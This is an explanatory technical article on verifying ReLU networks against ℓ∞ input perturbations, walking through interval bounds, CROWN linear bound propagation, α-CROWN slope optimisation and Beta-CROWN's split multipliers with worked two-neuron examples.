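# Beta-CROWN and linear bound propagation for verifying ReLU networks under ℓ∞ perturbations

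## What does it mean to verify a ReLU network against small input changes?

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tested. Beta-CROWN does this for networks of ReLU neurons, a simple and widely used type. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Beta-CROWN* for image classifiers, where the usual worry is that a change too small for a person to notice will change the network's answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described how very small changes to an image fool the best networks of the time with high probability, even when those networks classified the original image correctly. Beta-CROWN is still in use as the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier to which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026)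 give first place in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### The network and the question

A feedforward network sends numbers through a stack of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, sums them and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron then applies its activation function to z and passes the outcome on. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the activation function max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. With W⁽ⁱ⁾ for the weights of layer i, b⁽ⁱ⁾ for its biases and ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ for its values after ReLU, the whole computation is

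z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾,  ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ⁱ⁾),

starting from the input, ẑ⁽⁰⁾ = x. The last layer has no ReLU. Its values are the class scores, one per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

Suppose the image shows a cat. The network classifies it correctly if the cat score is higher than the score of every other class, such as dog or ship. Verification compares the correct class with one rival at a time. The margin f(x) is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival, so the correct class scores higher wherever f(x) is above zero. Since the difference of two scores is also a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, a verifier can fold the subtraction into the final weights and treat f as a network with a single output. A classifier with ten classes has nine such margins for each image.

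In this literature, a small change usually means one that stays within the ℓ∞ ball around the original image x₀, which is the set of all inputs in which no coordinate differs from x₀ by more than ε. This set is a box, a shape that keeps later computations fast. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and classifiers commonly use those numbers divided by 255, so ε = 2/255 lets every colour value of every pixel move up or down by as much as two steps, simultaneously and independently. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values. Even if only whole steps counted, each value would have five settings, and the box would hold roughly 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures, far too many to test individually.

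So the verification problem is this one:

Is min f(x), over all x with |xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j, greater than zero?

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that requirements with several "and" and "or" clauses can be put in the same form by adding a few layers to the end of the network. They also point out that verification requires only the sign of the minimum, not its exact value.

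### Attack and proof

One way to approach the minimum is to hunt for it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual hunter. It starts somewhere in the box, works out in which direction each input coordinate should move to make the network do worse on the correct label, takes a small step that way, and pulls back any coordinate that has left the box. In symbols, a step is

x ← Π( x + η · sign(∇ₓ L) ),

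where L is the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), η is the step size and Π is the pulling back. After some number of steps PGD returns an input x′. If f(x′) is negative, the matter is closed, because x′ is a counterexample and anyone can check it by running the network once. If f(x′) is positive, the attack has shown only that the minimum is no higher than f(x′). Every point in the box gives an upper bound of this kind, good or bad.

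A failed attack is some evidence that a network is robust, but not proof. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based methods would do no better, but conceded that their search could not exclude isolated points with a much larger loss. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran an exact verifier on networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack had. They also note that researchers have repeatedly announced defences that withstood existing attacks but failed against later ones.

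A verifier computes a provable lower bound on the minimum of f over the box. Beta-CROWN does this by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines and carrying the resulting linear bound back to the input. If the lower bound is above zero, no counterexample exists. Bunel and colleagues stress that verification requires proving that there are no counterexamples, which is different from failing to find one.

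With L for the verifier's lower bound and U for the attack's upper bound, the true minimum lies somewhere on the double line between them:

```
                      margin = 0
                          |
proved                    |     L=======U
undecided            L====|=====U
refuted      L=======U    |
                          |
     rival class wins     |     correct class wins
```

Proving robustness requires only the lower bound L, and refuting it requires only the upper bound U. The verifier *E-Globe* (2026) works on both bounds at once and stops as soon as the upper bound turns negative or the lower bound turns positive. Most of the difficulty is in the middle row. A lower bound of −0.5 with an upper bound of 0.8 could mean either that the network is robust and the lower bound is loose, or that PGD missed a counterexample. Determining which is true requires a tighter bound or a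 better attack.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Incomplete verifiers do prove some properties, and their proofs are valid, but on some inputs they can give no verdict however long they run. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that raising the limit lets it settle more cases.

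The VNN-COMP scoring rules show how the field weighs the outcomes. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a timeout. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, as many as it earns for 15 correct ones.

The usual summary for a whole test set is *verified accuracy*, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within the time limit. This is a lower bound on the network's robust accuracy, and its accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Wang and colleagues report both for a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, on 200 images. Beta-CROWN verified 44.0% of them, while 50.0% were classified correctly and withstood a PGD attack. Of the 200 images, 88 were therefore proved robust, 12 were undecided,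 and 100 were either misclassified or successfully attacked, so the network's robust accuracy on this set is between 44% and 50%. The two bounds can also be equal. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest were robust.

### Why exact answers are expensive

If ReLU were linear, verification would be easy, because minimising a linear function over a box takes one pass over the coordinates. ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing which side each neuron's input is on.

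Bounds on a neuron's pre-activation often show whether it is on or off for every input in the box. Suppose a neuron has pre-activation z = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 and the original input is x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.2, so that z = 0.9. With ε = 0.1, z stays between 0.7 and 1.1, so the neuron is on for every input in the box and its ReLU outputs z unchanged. If the upper bound on z were below zero, the neuron would be off for every input and always output zero. In both cases the neuron is *stable*. With ε = 0.5, z ranges from −0.1 to 1.9, and the neuron is *unstable* because some inputs switch it on and others switch it off. Larger perturbations tend to produce more unstable neurons, and so do looser bounds on the pre-activations, which can make a stable neuron look unstable.

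If every unstable neuron is fixed as either on or off, the network is linear on the part of the box where those states hold. The minimum over that part can then be found by solving a linear program, for which fast and reliable solvers exist. With N unstable neurons, there are up to 2ᴺ combinations of states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on prototype networks for a collision avoidance system in unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. These networks are tiny by most standards, but if all 300 neurons were unstable, there would be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

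That number is an upper bound because some combinations of active and inactive neurons can't occur. For example, a toy network in the same paper has one input x and two hidden neurons with pre-activations x and −x. Two neurons could have up to four combinations, but these two can never both be positive. Real networks also have many combinations that no input produces, and a good verifier rules out many of them at once.

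No method is likely to be fast on every network, though. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions, with an output that meets others, is NP-complete. An NP-complete problem is one whose "yes" answers are quick to check and which is as hard as any problem with that feature; nobody knows an algorithm that solves all cases in polynomial time. Their argument turns 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, one has to make each variable true or false so that every clause, an "or" of three terms, is true. Each variable becomes an input with value 0 or 1. Then 1 − x acts as "not", and 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) acts as "or", since it equals 1 if at least one q is 1 and 0 if none is. The network adds up the n clause outputs, and the sum can reach n only if all the clauses can be true together,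 so a fast method for the network question would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The original proof had gaps. It must force real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1, but the device it uses also allows an input of one half. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this step and another, which concerned the size of the numbers a checker would have to handle. The theorem still holds, and the paper strengthened it by showing that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. But the paper also proved that if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, the problem is solvable in polynomial time, however many inputs there are. A stable neuron is linear on the box and adds no case to consider, so the relevant count is the number of unstable neurons.

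These results concern the search for a counterexample. Verification asks whether none exists, so the correct term for its hardness is coNP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any input set with nonzero volume, which includes every ℓ∞ ball with ε > 0.

The worst-case difficulty of verification is a poor guide to how long it usually takes. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, could need several hours to verify a single input to a 300-neuron network. Yet Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, because a large fraction of the neurons were stable. On one MNIST classifier trained for robustness, their solver took 3.5 seconds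 per image on average and explored no branches for the median image. Robust training accounts for much of this speed, since normally trained networks took far longer.

### The line of descent

The first exact verifiers used general-purpose solvers, either SMT solvers such as Reluplex, which combine logical search with arithmetic, or mixed-integer solvers, which give each unstable neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1. Other methods gave up exactness for speed. In 2018, Wong and Kolter bounded the margin with a convex relaxation of the network, and CROWN propagated linear bounds backwards through the layers. DeepPoly followed in 2019 with bounds so close to CROWN's that Wang and colleagues list the two as one baseline. Bunel and colleagues connected the exact and approximate approaches at NeurIPS 2018 by showing that Reluplex and a similar solver, Planet, were both forms of branch and bound,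 a search that computes a bound, splits the problem where the bound is too weak and tries again. Any quickly computed bound could then be used inside an exact search. In 2021, Xu and colleagues did this with CROWN-style bounds, running many subproblems at a time on graphics processors. Splitting on a neuron adds a condition, such as its pre-activation being positive, that restricts which inputs remain to be checked. Their propagated bounds ignored this restriction, so the method still needed a slow linear programming solver to be complete. Beta-CROWN, first released in March 2021 and presented at NeurIPS later that year, includes the split conditions in the bound itself.

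## How does linear bound propagation compute a guaranteed bound?

Linear bound propagation looks for a linear function of the input that stays below the network's margin everywhere in the box. Minimising that linear function is easy, and its minimum is a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show most of the steps:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂
z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂
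f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 1.75

Both inputs range from −1 to 1, so the input set is an ℓ∞ ball with centre (0, 0) and ε = 1. The property to prove is f > 0.

This network is small enough to check by hand. The difference z₂ − z₁ equals x₁, which is at most 1, and ReLU never widens the difference between two numbers. So ReLU(z₂) exceeds ReLU(z₁) by at most 1, and f is at least 1.75 − 1 = 0.75. It equals 0.75 at the point (1, −1), where z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1. The property is therefore true. But this argument relies on z₂ − z₁ being equal to x₁, which is specific to this network, and a verifier needs a procedure that works on any network.

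### Intervals, and what they lose

The crudest such procedure is interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation. It computes a range for each neuron's value, layer by layer, starting from the input. With both inputs in [−1, 1], z₁ lies in [−2, 2] and z₂ in [−3, 3]. After ReLU, the ranges are [0, 2] and [0, 3]. The lowest value of f consistent with these ranges is 0 − 3 + 1.75 = −1.25.

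The bound of −1.25 is sound, but it is 2 below the true minimum, which is too loose to verify the property. Reaching −1.25 would require the first neuron to output 0 while the second outputs 3. But the second neuron outputs 3 only at the input (1, 1), where the first neuron outputs 2. The two outputs depend on the same inputs, and computing a separate range for each neuron ignores that dependence.

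This loss occurs even without ReLU. The difference z₁ − z₂ equals −x₁, so it lies between −1 and 1, but interval arithmetic subtracts the range [−3, 3] from [−2, 2] and gets [−5, 5], which is five times too wide. In general, interval arithmetic takes the absolute values of each layer's weights before multiplying the layers together. Computing the exact range of a linear function requires multiplying the layers first, so that positive and negative contributions can cancel, and then taking absolute values. In a deep network, the loss recurs at every layer.

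The remedy is to keep a formula in x₁ and x₂ and turn it into numbers only at the end. According to *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021), this is why Fast-Lin, an early linear method, gives tighter bounds than intervals do.

### Two lines around a ReLU

Formulas pass through the linear part of a layer without any error. ReLU is the obstacle, and the way around it is to enclose it between two straight lines. Suppose the verifier already has bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on a neuron's pre-activation. A stable neuron is already linear on the box and needs no approximation. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, gets this relaxation:

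αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the endpoints of ReLU's graph over the interval, (l, 0) and (u, u). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line between those points. The lower line goes through the origin with an adjustable slope α. It is valid for every α from 0 to 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. With α = 0 the line matches ReLU for negative z, and with α = 1 it matches for positive z. For α strictly between 0 and 1, it touches the graph only at zero.

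Both neurons in the two-neuron network are unstable. Their upper lines are 0.5z₁ + 1 and 0.5z₂ + 1.5. The error of an upper line is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l), so widening the interval [l, u] increases this error.

Zero and z are both valid linear lower bounds on ReLU(z), and using both would give a tighter relaxation. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that their verifier, DeepPoly, keeps only one because the number of constraints could otherwise grow very quickly as the analysis moves through the layers. With one lower and one upper bound, each ReLU term is replaced by a single linear term, so the formula never has more than one coefficient per neuron.

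### Back to the input

Which of the two lines should replace ReLU(z) in the formula for f? For a lower bound on f, every replacement must make the formula smaller or leave it as it is. ReLU(z₁) has the coefficient +1 in f, so its lower line is the right one. ReLU(z₂) has the coefficient −1. Subtracting more makes f smaller, so here the upper line is needed. The result is

f ≥ αz₁ − (0.5z₂ + 1.5) + 1.75.

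More generally, if w is the coefficient on ReLU(z), the replacement follows these rules:

| Neuron | Sign of w | New coefficient, on z | Added constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| always on (l ≥ 0) | any | w | 0 |
| always off (u ≤ 0) | any | 0 | 0 |
| unstable | w ≥ 0 | αw | 0 |
| unstable | w < 0 | wu/(u − l) | −wul/(u − l) |

Wang and colleagues point out that a free slope α appears only in the third row. For an upper bound on f, the two unstable rows swap.

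The next step is to write out z₁ and z₂ in terms of the inputs and collect terms:

f ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(2x₁ + x₂) + 0.25 = (α − 1)x₁ + (α − 0.5)x₂ + 0.25.

The shared inputs make the bound tighter. The first neuron contributes α to the coefficient of x₁ and the second contributes −1, and these partly cancel before the method applies the limits on x₁.

What remains is to minimise a linear function over a box, and each coordinate can be handled alone. If its coefficient is positive, the coordinate goes to the bottom of its range, and if negative, to the top. For a linear bound aᵀx + c over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the minimum is

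aᵀx₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. (For other norms, a different measure of a takes the place of ‖a‖₁.) In the example x₀ is zero and ε is 1, so the lower bound on f is

0.25 − |α − 1| − |α − 0.5|.

At α = 0 this gives −1.25, no better than intervals. At α = 1 it gives −0.25.

A network with more hidden layers needs the same two moves again and again. This is the method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, named CROWN:

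1. Begin at the output. The last layer's weights are the coefficients on the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs, and its bias is the constant.
2. Go through the ReLUs with the table above, which turns coefficients on ReLU outputs into coefficients on pre-activations.
3. Go through the linear layer. Since z = Wẑ + b, multiply the row of coefficients by W to get coefficients on the previous layer's outputs, and add the coefficients times b to the constant.
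4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formula contains only x, then minimise it over the box.

In step 2, the w that determines which line a neuron gets is its coefficient summed over every path from the neuron to the output. The same neuron may therefore get its lower line when the verifier bounds "cat minus dog" and its upper line when it bounds "cat minus ship".

Step 2 can only lower the formula and step 3 is exact, so the final linear function lies below f at every point of the box, whatever values of α are used. A poor choice of α makes the bound looser, but it remains valid.

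The bound can be looser than the interval bound, though. If the output were just ReLU(z₁), intervals would give a lower bound of 0, while back-substitution with α = 1 would give −2, because it replaces ReLU(z₁) with the line z₁, which falls to −2. A verifier can compute both bounds and keep the larger.

Only the table is specific to ReLU. The rest of the procedure works for any activation function that can be bounded above and below by straight lines on [l, u]. Zhang and colleagues built CROWN for general activation functions and used tangents and chords to derive such lines for the S-shaped functions tanh, sigmoid and arctan.

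### Bounds for the hidden neurons

The final pass can't start until every hidden neuron has the l and u used in the table. In the two-neuron network, they came from interval arithmetic, which is exact for the first layer because its pre-activations are linear in x and the input set is a box. Interval arithmetic is generally not exact for deeper layers, so CROWN uses its own procedure for them. It treats each hidden pre-activation as the output of a shorter network and propagates one bound for its minimum and one for its maximum back to the input. CROWN has to process the layers in order because the bounds for layer 3, for example, depend on the lines drawn around the ReLUs of layers 1 and 2.

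Singh and colleagues work through a small case in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1], feed two neurons with pre-activations p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂. A neuron in the second hidden layer adds their ReLU outputs. Interval arithmetic bounds each output above by 2, so it bounds the sum by 4. Linear bound propagation instead bounds the outputs above by the lines 0.5p + 1 and 0.5q + 1. The sum is then at most 0.5(p + q) + 2 = x₁ + 2, which lowers the upper bound to 3, compared with a true maximum of 2.

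Loose intermediate bounds loosen the final bound. Suppose the range for z₂ in the two-neuron network were [−4, 4] instead of [−3, 3]. The upper line would become 0.5z₂ + 2, and the final bound would fall by 0.5 for every choice of α. Loose bounds also add avoidable error wherever they make a stable neuron look unstable.

These passes account for most of the computation. With n neurons in every layer, bounding all the neurons of a layer together requires multiplying n × n matrices. Each multiplication takes about n³ operations, and layer k needs roughly k of them. Zhang and colleagues give the total as O(m²n³) for a network with m layers and n outputs. Doubling the depth therefore takes about four times as many operations, and doubling the width about eight times as many. On a single processor core, CROWN took about a minute for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

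A minute is tolerable once per image, but it is a serious obstacle inside branch and bound, which may create thousands of subproblems for one image, each with slightly different constraints. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives an example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Propagating all the bounds again can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while keeping the linear formulas from the first pass and minimising them over a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds. According to the paper, existing implementations usually compute the intermediate bounds once at the start, keep them fixed, and use the remaining computation to bound the output.

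### Choosing α

Several groups developed nearly the same method around 2018, and much of the difference between their versions is in how they choose the lower line. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, so α = u/(u − l). On small networks, it certified perturbation sizes within a factor of two to three of the exact limit found by Reluplex, and ran more than 10,000 times faster. CROWN lets the two slopes differ. Its heuristic sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and ReLU. DeepPoly also chooses the lower line by area, but is formulated as abstract interpretation, a general theory for analysing programs with sets of possible values.

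*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) relaxes the network to a linear program and then takes the dual, a companion problem in which every feasible point gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. This Wong–Kolter dual has the form of a network almost identical to the one that computes gradients in training, so one backward pass yields a bound. The dual has a free variable, also written α, for each unstable neuron. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identifies this variable with CROWN's slope, citing a 2019 result by Salman and others.

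The choice of slope affects how large a perturbation can be certified. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on 100 test images per network, searching for the largest ε that each method could certify. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN certified an average ε of 0.00169 under ℓ∞ perturbations, 26% larger than Fast-Lin's 0.00134, but took 17 seconds instead of 9. Both averages are less than half of one brightness step (1/255, or about 0.0039).

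Minimising an area is only a guess at what will help the final bound, because it looks at one neuron at a time and ignores what the rest of the network does with its output. The two-neuron network shows how arbitrary the guess can be. The range of z₁ is [−2, 2], so the areas for α = 0 and α = 1 are equal. CROWN's rule settles the tie in favour of 1 and DeepPoly's in favour of 0:

| Method | α for neuron 1 | Lower bound on f |
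|---|---|---|
| Intervals | none | −1.25 |
| DeepPoly's rule | 0 | −1.25 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| CROWN's rule | 1 | −0.25 |
| Best possible α | 0.5 to 1 | −0.25 |
| True minimum | | 0.75 |

Xu and colleagues replaced the guess with a search. Since every α in [0, 1] gives a valid bound, one can look for the values that give the highest:

max over α of ( min over x in the box of L(x, α) ),

where L(x, α) is the propagated linear function. The inner minimum has the formula given above. For the outer maximum they use projected gradient ascent. As in the PGD attack, each step follows the gradient and pulls back any value that has left its range, but here the values are the slopes and the range is [0, 1]. This method, now usually known as α-CROWN, reuses the software that trains networks, with the slopes in place of the weights. Xu and colleagues report that on a graphics processor it can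 be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

On the two-neuron network, the search for the slope α takes three steps. The bound is 0.25 − |α − 1| − |α − 0.5|, which rises by 2 per unit of α when α is below 0.5. Starting from α = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the search moves α to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the bound improves from −1.25 to −0.85, −0.45 and −0.25. The search stops at α = 0.6 because the gradient there is zero.

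In a deeper network, the intermediate bounds also come from propagation, so they depend on their own slopes, which α-CROWN can tune too. A better slope in an early layer may tighten a later neuron's range, which lowers that neuron's upper line. Tuning these slopes adds many variables to the optimization, and gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the best values. The bound is valid at every step, so it is safe to stop early.

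### Software

The most widely used implementation is auto_LiRPA (linear relaxation based perturbation analysis), a Python library that computes bounds for two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) present Luna, which they describe as the first C++ implementation of α-CROWN. They wrote it so that verifiers written in other languages could call it without starting Python.

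Luna first runs a forward pass with intervals to identify neurons that are certainly stable. It then runs backward passes to tighten the bounds of hidden layers, except where the intervals are already exact or a layer has no unstable neurons. A final backward pass bounds the output. The α search starts from the slopes from this first round and repeats the whole analysis with new slopes at each iteration.

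The search optimizes only the output bound, so it may loosen an intermediate bound, which can make more neurons unstable. LeCates and Wu address this in Luna by keeping the tightest intermediate bounds found so far. Luna also tunes separate slopes for the lower and upper output bounds, because the best slopes for one are rarely the best for the other.

LeCates and Wu compared their tool, Luna, with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets of VNN-COMP 2025, using 20 search iterations for each tool. On CPUs, Luna's bounds were tighter on average for five sets, equal for four and slightly looser for two. Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 instances within 300 seconds, while auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On GPUs, both tools finished every instance, and Luna was about 1.5 to 4 times faster, depending on the set. Since the bounds are so similar, Luna's advantage is mainly speed. These timings cover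 computing bounds and don't show how many properties each tool can prove.

### The gap that α cannot close

For the two-neuron network, faster software would only reach −0.25 sooner. The property is true and remains unproved.

When a bound fails to verify the network, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses the corner of the box where the linear function is lowest as a candidate counterexample. The signs of the function's coefficients determine this corner. With α = 0.75, the linear bound is −0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.25, which has its minimum of −0.25 at (1, −1). The network's output there is f = 0.75, so this point is not a counterexample, and the gap of 1 comes from the relaxation.

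At that point z₁ is 0, where the lower line of the first neuron is exact. The second neuron has z₂ = 1 and outputs 1, but its upper line gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. This excess of 1 is the whole difference between 0.75 and −0.25. Changing α doesn't affect it, because α belongs to the first neuron's lower line. Tighter intermediate bounds wouldn't help either, because z₂ takes every value from −3 to 3. To remove the error, the verifier has to handle z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 separately, so that ReLU(z₂) is linear in each case.

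## How does splitting on a neuron's sign tighten the bound, and what does β add?

Splitting on z₂ alone is enough to verify the two-neuron network. If z₂ ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs exactly z₂, and with α = 1 for the first neuron the bound is f ≥ z₁ − z₂ + 1.75 = 1.75 − x₁, which is at least 0.75. If z₂ < 0, the second neuron outputs 0, and with α = 0 the bound is 1.75. Every input in the box belongs to one of these two subproblems, so the property holds.

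A verifier choosing among hundreds of unstable neurons won't always pick such a good one. If it splits on z₁ first, plain CROWN has a problem that β removes.

### Two effects of a split

A split on z₁ creates one subproblem with z₁ ≥ 0 and another with z₁ < 0. In each, the first neuron's ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. The split also restricts each subproblem to the inputs on one side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which make up half of the box. In higher dimensions, the region on one side of such a boundary is called a half-space.

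CROWN can easily use the first effect. Xu and colleagues reset the neuron's lower or upper bound to zero, which moves the neuron to the "always on" or "always off" row of the replacement table. CROWN cannot use the second effect, because its last step minimises a linear function with a quick formula that works only over the whole box.

Take the subproblem z₁ < 0. The first neuron outputs 0. The second keeps its old range of [−3, 3] and its old upper line, since Wang and colleagues, in their own experiments, updated the bounds of the split neurons only. The result is

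f ≥ 0 − (0.5z₂ + 1.5) + 1.75 = −x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.25.

This is lowest over the box at (1, 1), where it equals −1.25. The bound before the split was −0.25, so splitting has made it worse. This happens because the minimum is taken at a point outside the subproblem. At (1, 1), z₁ = 2, so setting the first neuron's output to 0 there is wrong.

A verifier can always keep the earlier bound of −0.25, since a bound that holds on the whole box also holds on any part of it, but then the split does not tighten the bound. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the same problem in verifying networks that control physical systems.

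### A penalty for being on the wrong side

The remedy is to make points like (1, 1) expensive. Choose a number β ≥ 0 and add βz₁ to the formula. Wherever z₁ ≤ 0, this term is zero or negative, so it can only lower the formula, which therefore remains a valid lower bound on the subproblem. Where z₁ is positive, the term raises the formula. (Using z₁ ≤ 0 instead of z₁ < 0 adds only the boundary to the subproblem, which does no harm.)

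With the extra term, the bound becomes

f ≥ −x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.25 + β(x₁ + x₂) = (β − 1)x₁ + (β − 0.5)x₂ + 0.25,

and its minimum over the box is

0.25 − |β − 1| − |β − 0.5|.

At β = 0 the bound is −1.25, as before. Increasing β adds 2β to the value at (1, 1), where z₁ = 2, so the bound rises to −0.25 at β = 0.5. It stays there until β = 1 and then falls, because the added term lowers the value at some points that satisfy the split below −0.25.

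This is the formula from before the split with β in place of α, because both are slopes of a line that must not rise above ReLU. Before the split, α had to be at least 0 for the negative side of ReLU and at most 1 for the positive side. In the subproblem z₁ ≤ 0, only the first requirement remains, so β can be any non-negative number. In the subproblem z₁ ≥ 0, the corresponding term is −βz₁, so the first neuron contributes (1 − β)z₁, whose slope can be any number up to 1. Plain CROWN fixes these two slopes at 0 and 1 respectively, while β lets them be adjusted.

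For z₁ ≥ 0, the bound is

f ≥ (1 − β)z₁ − (0.5z₂ + 1.5) + 1.75 = −βx₁ + (0.5 − β)x₂ + 0.25,

which is at least 0.25 − β − |0.5 − β|. The best value is again −0.25, and β = 0 already achieves it.

No choice of β raises the lower bound for either subproblem above −0.25. Both formulas equal −0.25 at (1, −1). Since z₁ is zero there, the point belongs to both subproblems and the penalty is zero for every β. The remaining error comes from the second neuron's upper line, and only a split on z₂ can remove it.

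### The derivation for a whole layer

A larger network may have many split neurons, each with its own multiplier. Wang and colleagues record the directions of the splits in a diagonal matrix S, with one entry per neuron:

- Sⱼⱼ = −1 if the split is zⱼ ≥ 0,
- Sⱼⱼ = +1 if the split is zⱼ ≤ 0,
- Sⱼⱼ = 0 if the verifier has not split neuron j.

With these signs, every term βⱼSⱼⱼzⱼ is zero or negative at a point that satisfies the splits.

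Suppose the backward pass has just gone through a layer of ReLUs. Let A be the row of coefficients on the ReLU outputs, and D the diagonal matrix of slopes from the replacement table. The pass has then established that f ≥ ADz + d for some constant d. Write C for the box and Z for the set of pre-activations that satisfy the splits, and assume for now that all the splits are in this layer. The smallest value of the right-hand side on the subproblem is

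min over x ∈ C with z ∈ Z of ( ADz + d )
= min over x ∈ C of max over β ≥ 0 of ( ADz + βᵀSz + d )
≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x ∈ C of ( ADz + βᵀSz + d ).

The equality replaces the split constraints with multipliers. If x satisfies all the splits, no β can raise the value, and β = 0 leaves it unchanged. If x violates a split, increasing the corresponding βⱼ raises the value without limit, so the outer minimum is never attained at that x.

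The inequality, known as weak duality, comes from exchanging the minimum and the maximum. β can depend on x in the second line but must be the same for every x in the third, so the third line is at most equal to the second.

After the exchange, the inner minimum runs over the plain box again, and the added term βᵀSz is linear in z. Back-substitution can therefore carry on as usual. The coefficients on z are now AD + βᵀS, and substituting z = Wẑ + b gives the coefficients on the previous layer's outputs:

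A_new = (AD + βᵀS)W.

The verifier adds (AD + βᵀS)b to the constant. It then repeats these steps at the next ReLU layer, using that layer's own multipliers. The only change to the four-step CROWN procedure is one addition between steps 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues note that an existing CROWN program needs only this small modification.

The same addition works for a split neuron deep in the network, even though its pre-activation isn't a linear function of the input. Beta-CROWN adds the term βⱼSⱼⱼzⱼ to the formula at that neuron's layer and propagates it backwards with the other terms. Relaxing the earlier ReLUs may weaken this term, as it weakens the rest of the formula, but the bound remains valid.

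### The theorem and its closed form

Carrying the formula all the way back to the input gives the main result of Wang and colleagues, their Theorem 3.1:

min over x ∈ C with z ∈ Z of f(x) ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x ∈ C of ( (a + Pβ)ᵀx + qᵀβ + c ).

The vector a and the constant c are what CROWN would produce with each split neuron set to on or off. P and q determine how the multipliers affect the bound. Each split neuron has one column in P, which contains the input coefficients of its pre-activation, multiplied by −1 or +1 according to S. Its entry in q is the matching constant. For a first-layer neuron, these are its weights and bias with the sign given by S. In the subproblem z₁ ≤ 0 above, a = (−1, −0.5), c = 0.25, the column of P is (1, 1), and q is 0 because z₁ has no bias.

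For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the inner minimum has the same kind of formula as in CROWN:

g(β) = aᵀx₀ + c + (Pᵀx₀ + q)ᵀβ − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁,

and the bound is the maximum of g(β) over β ≥ 0.

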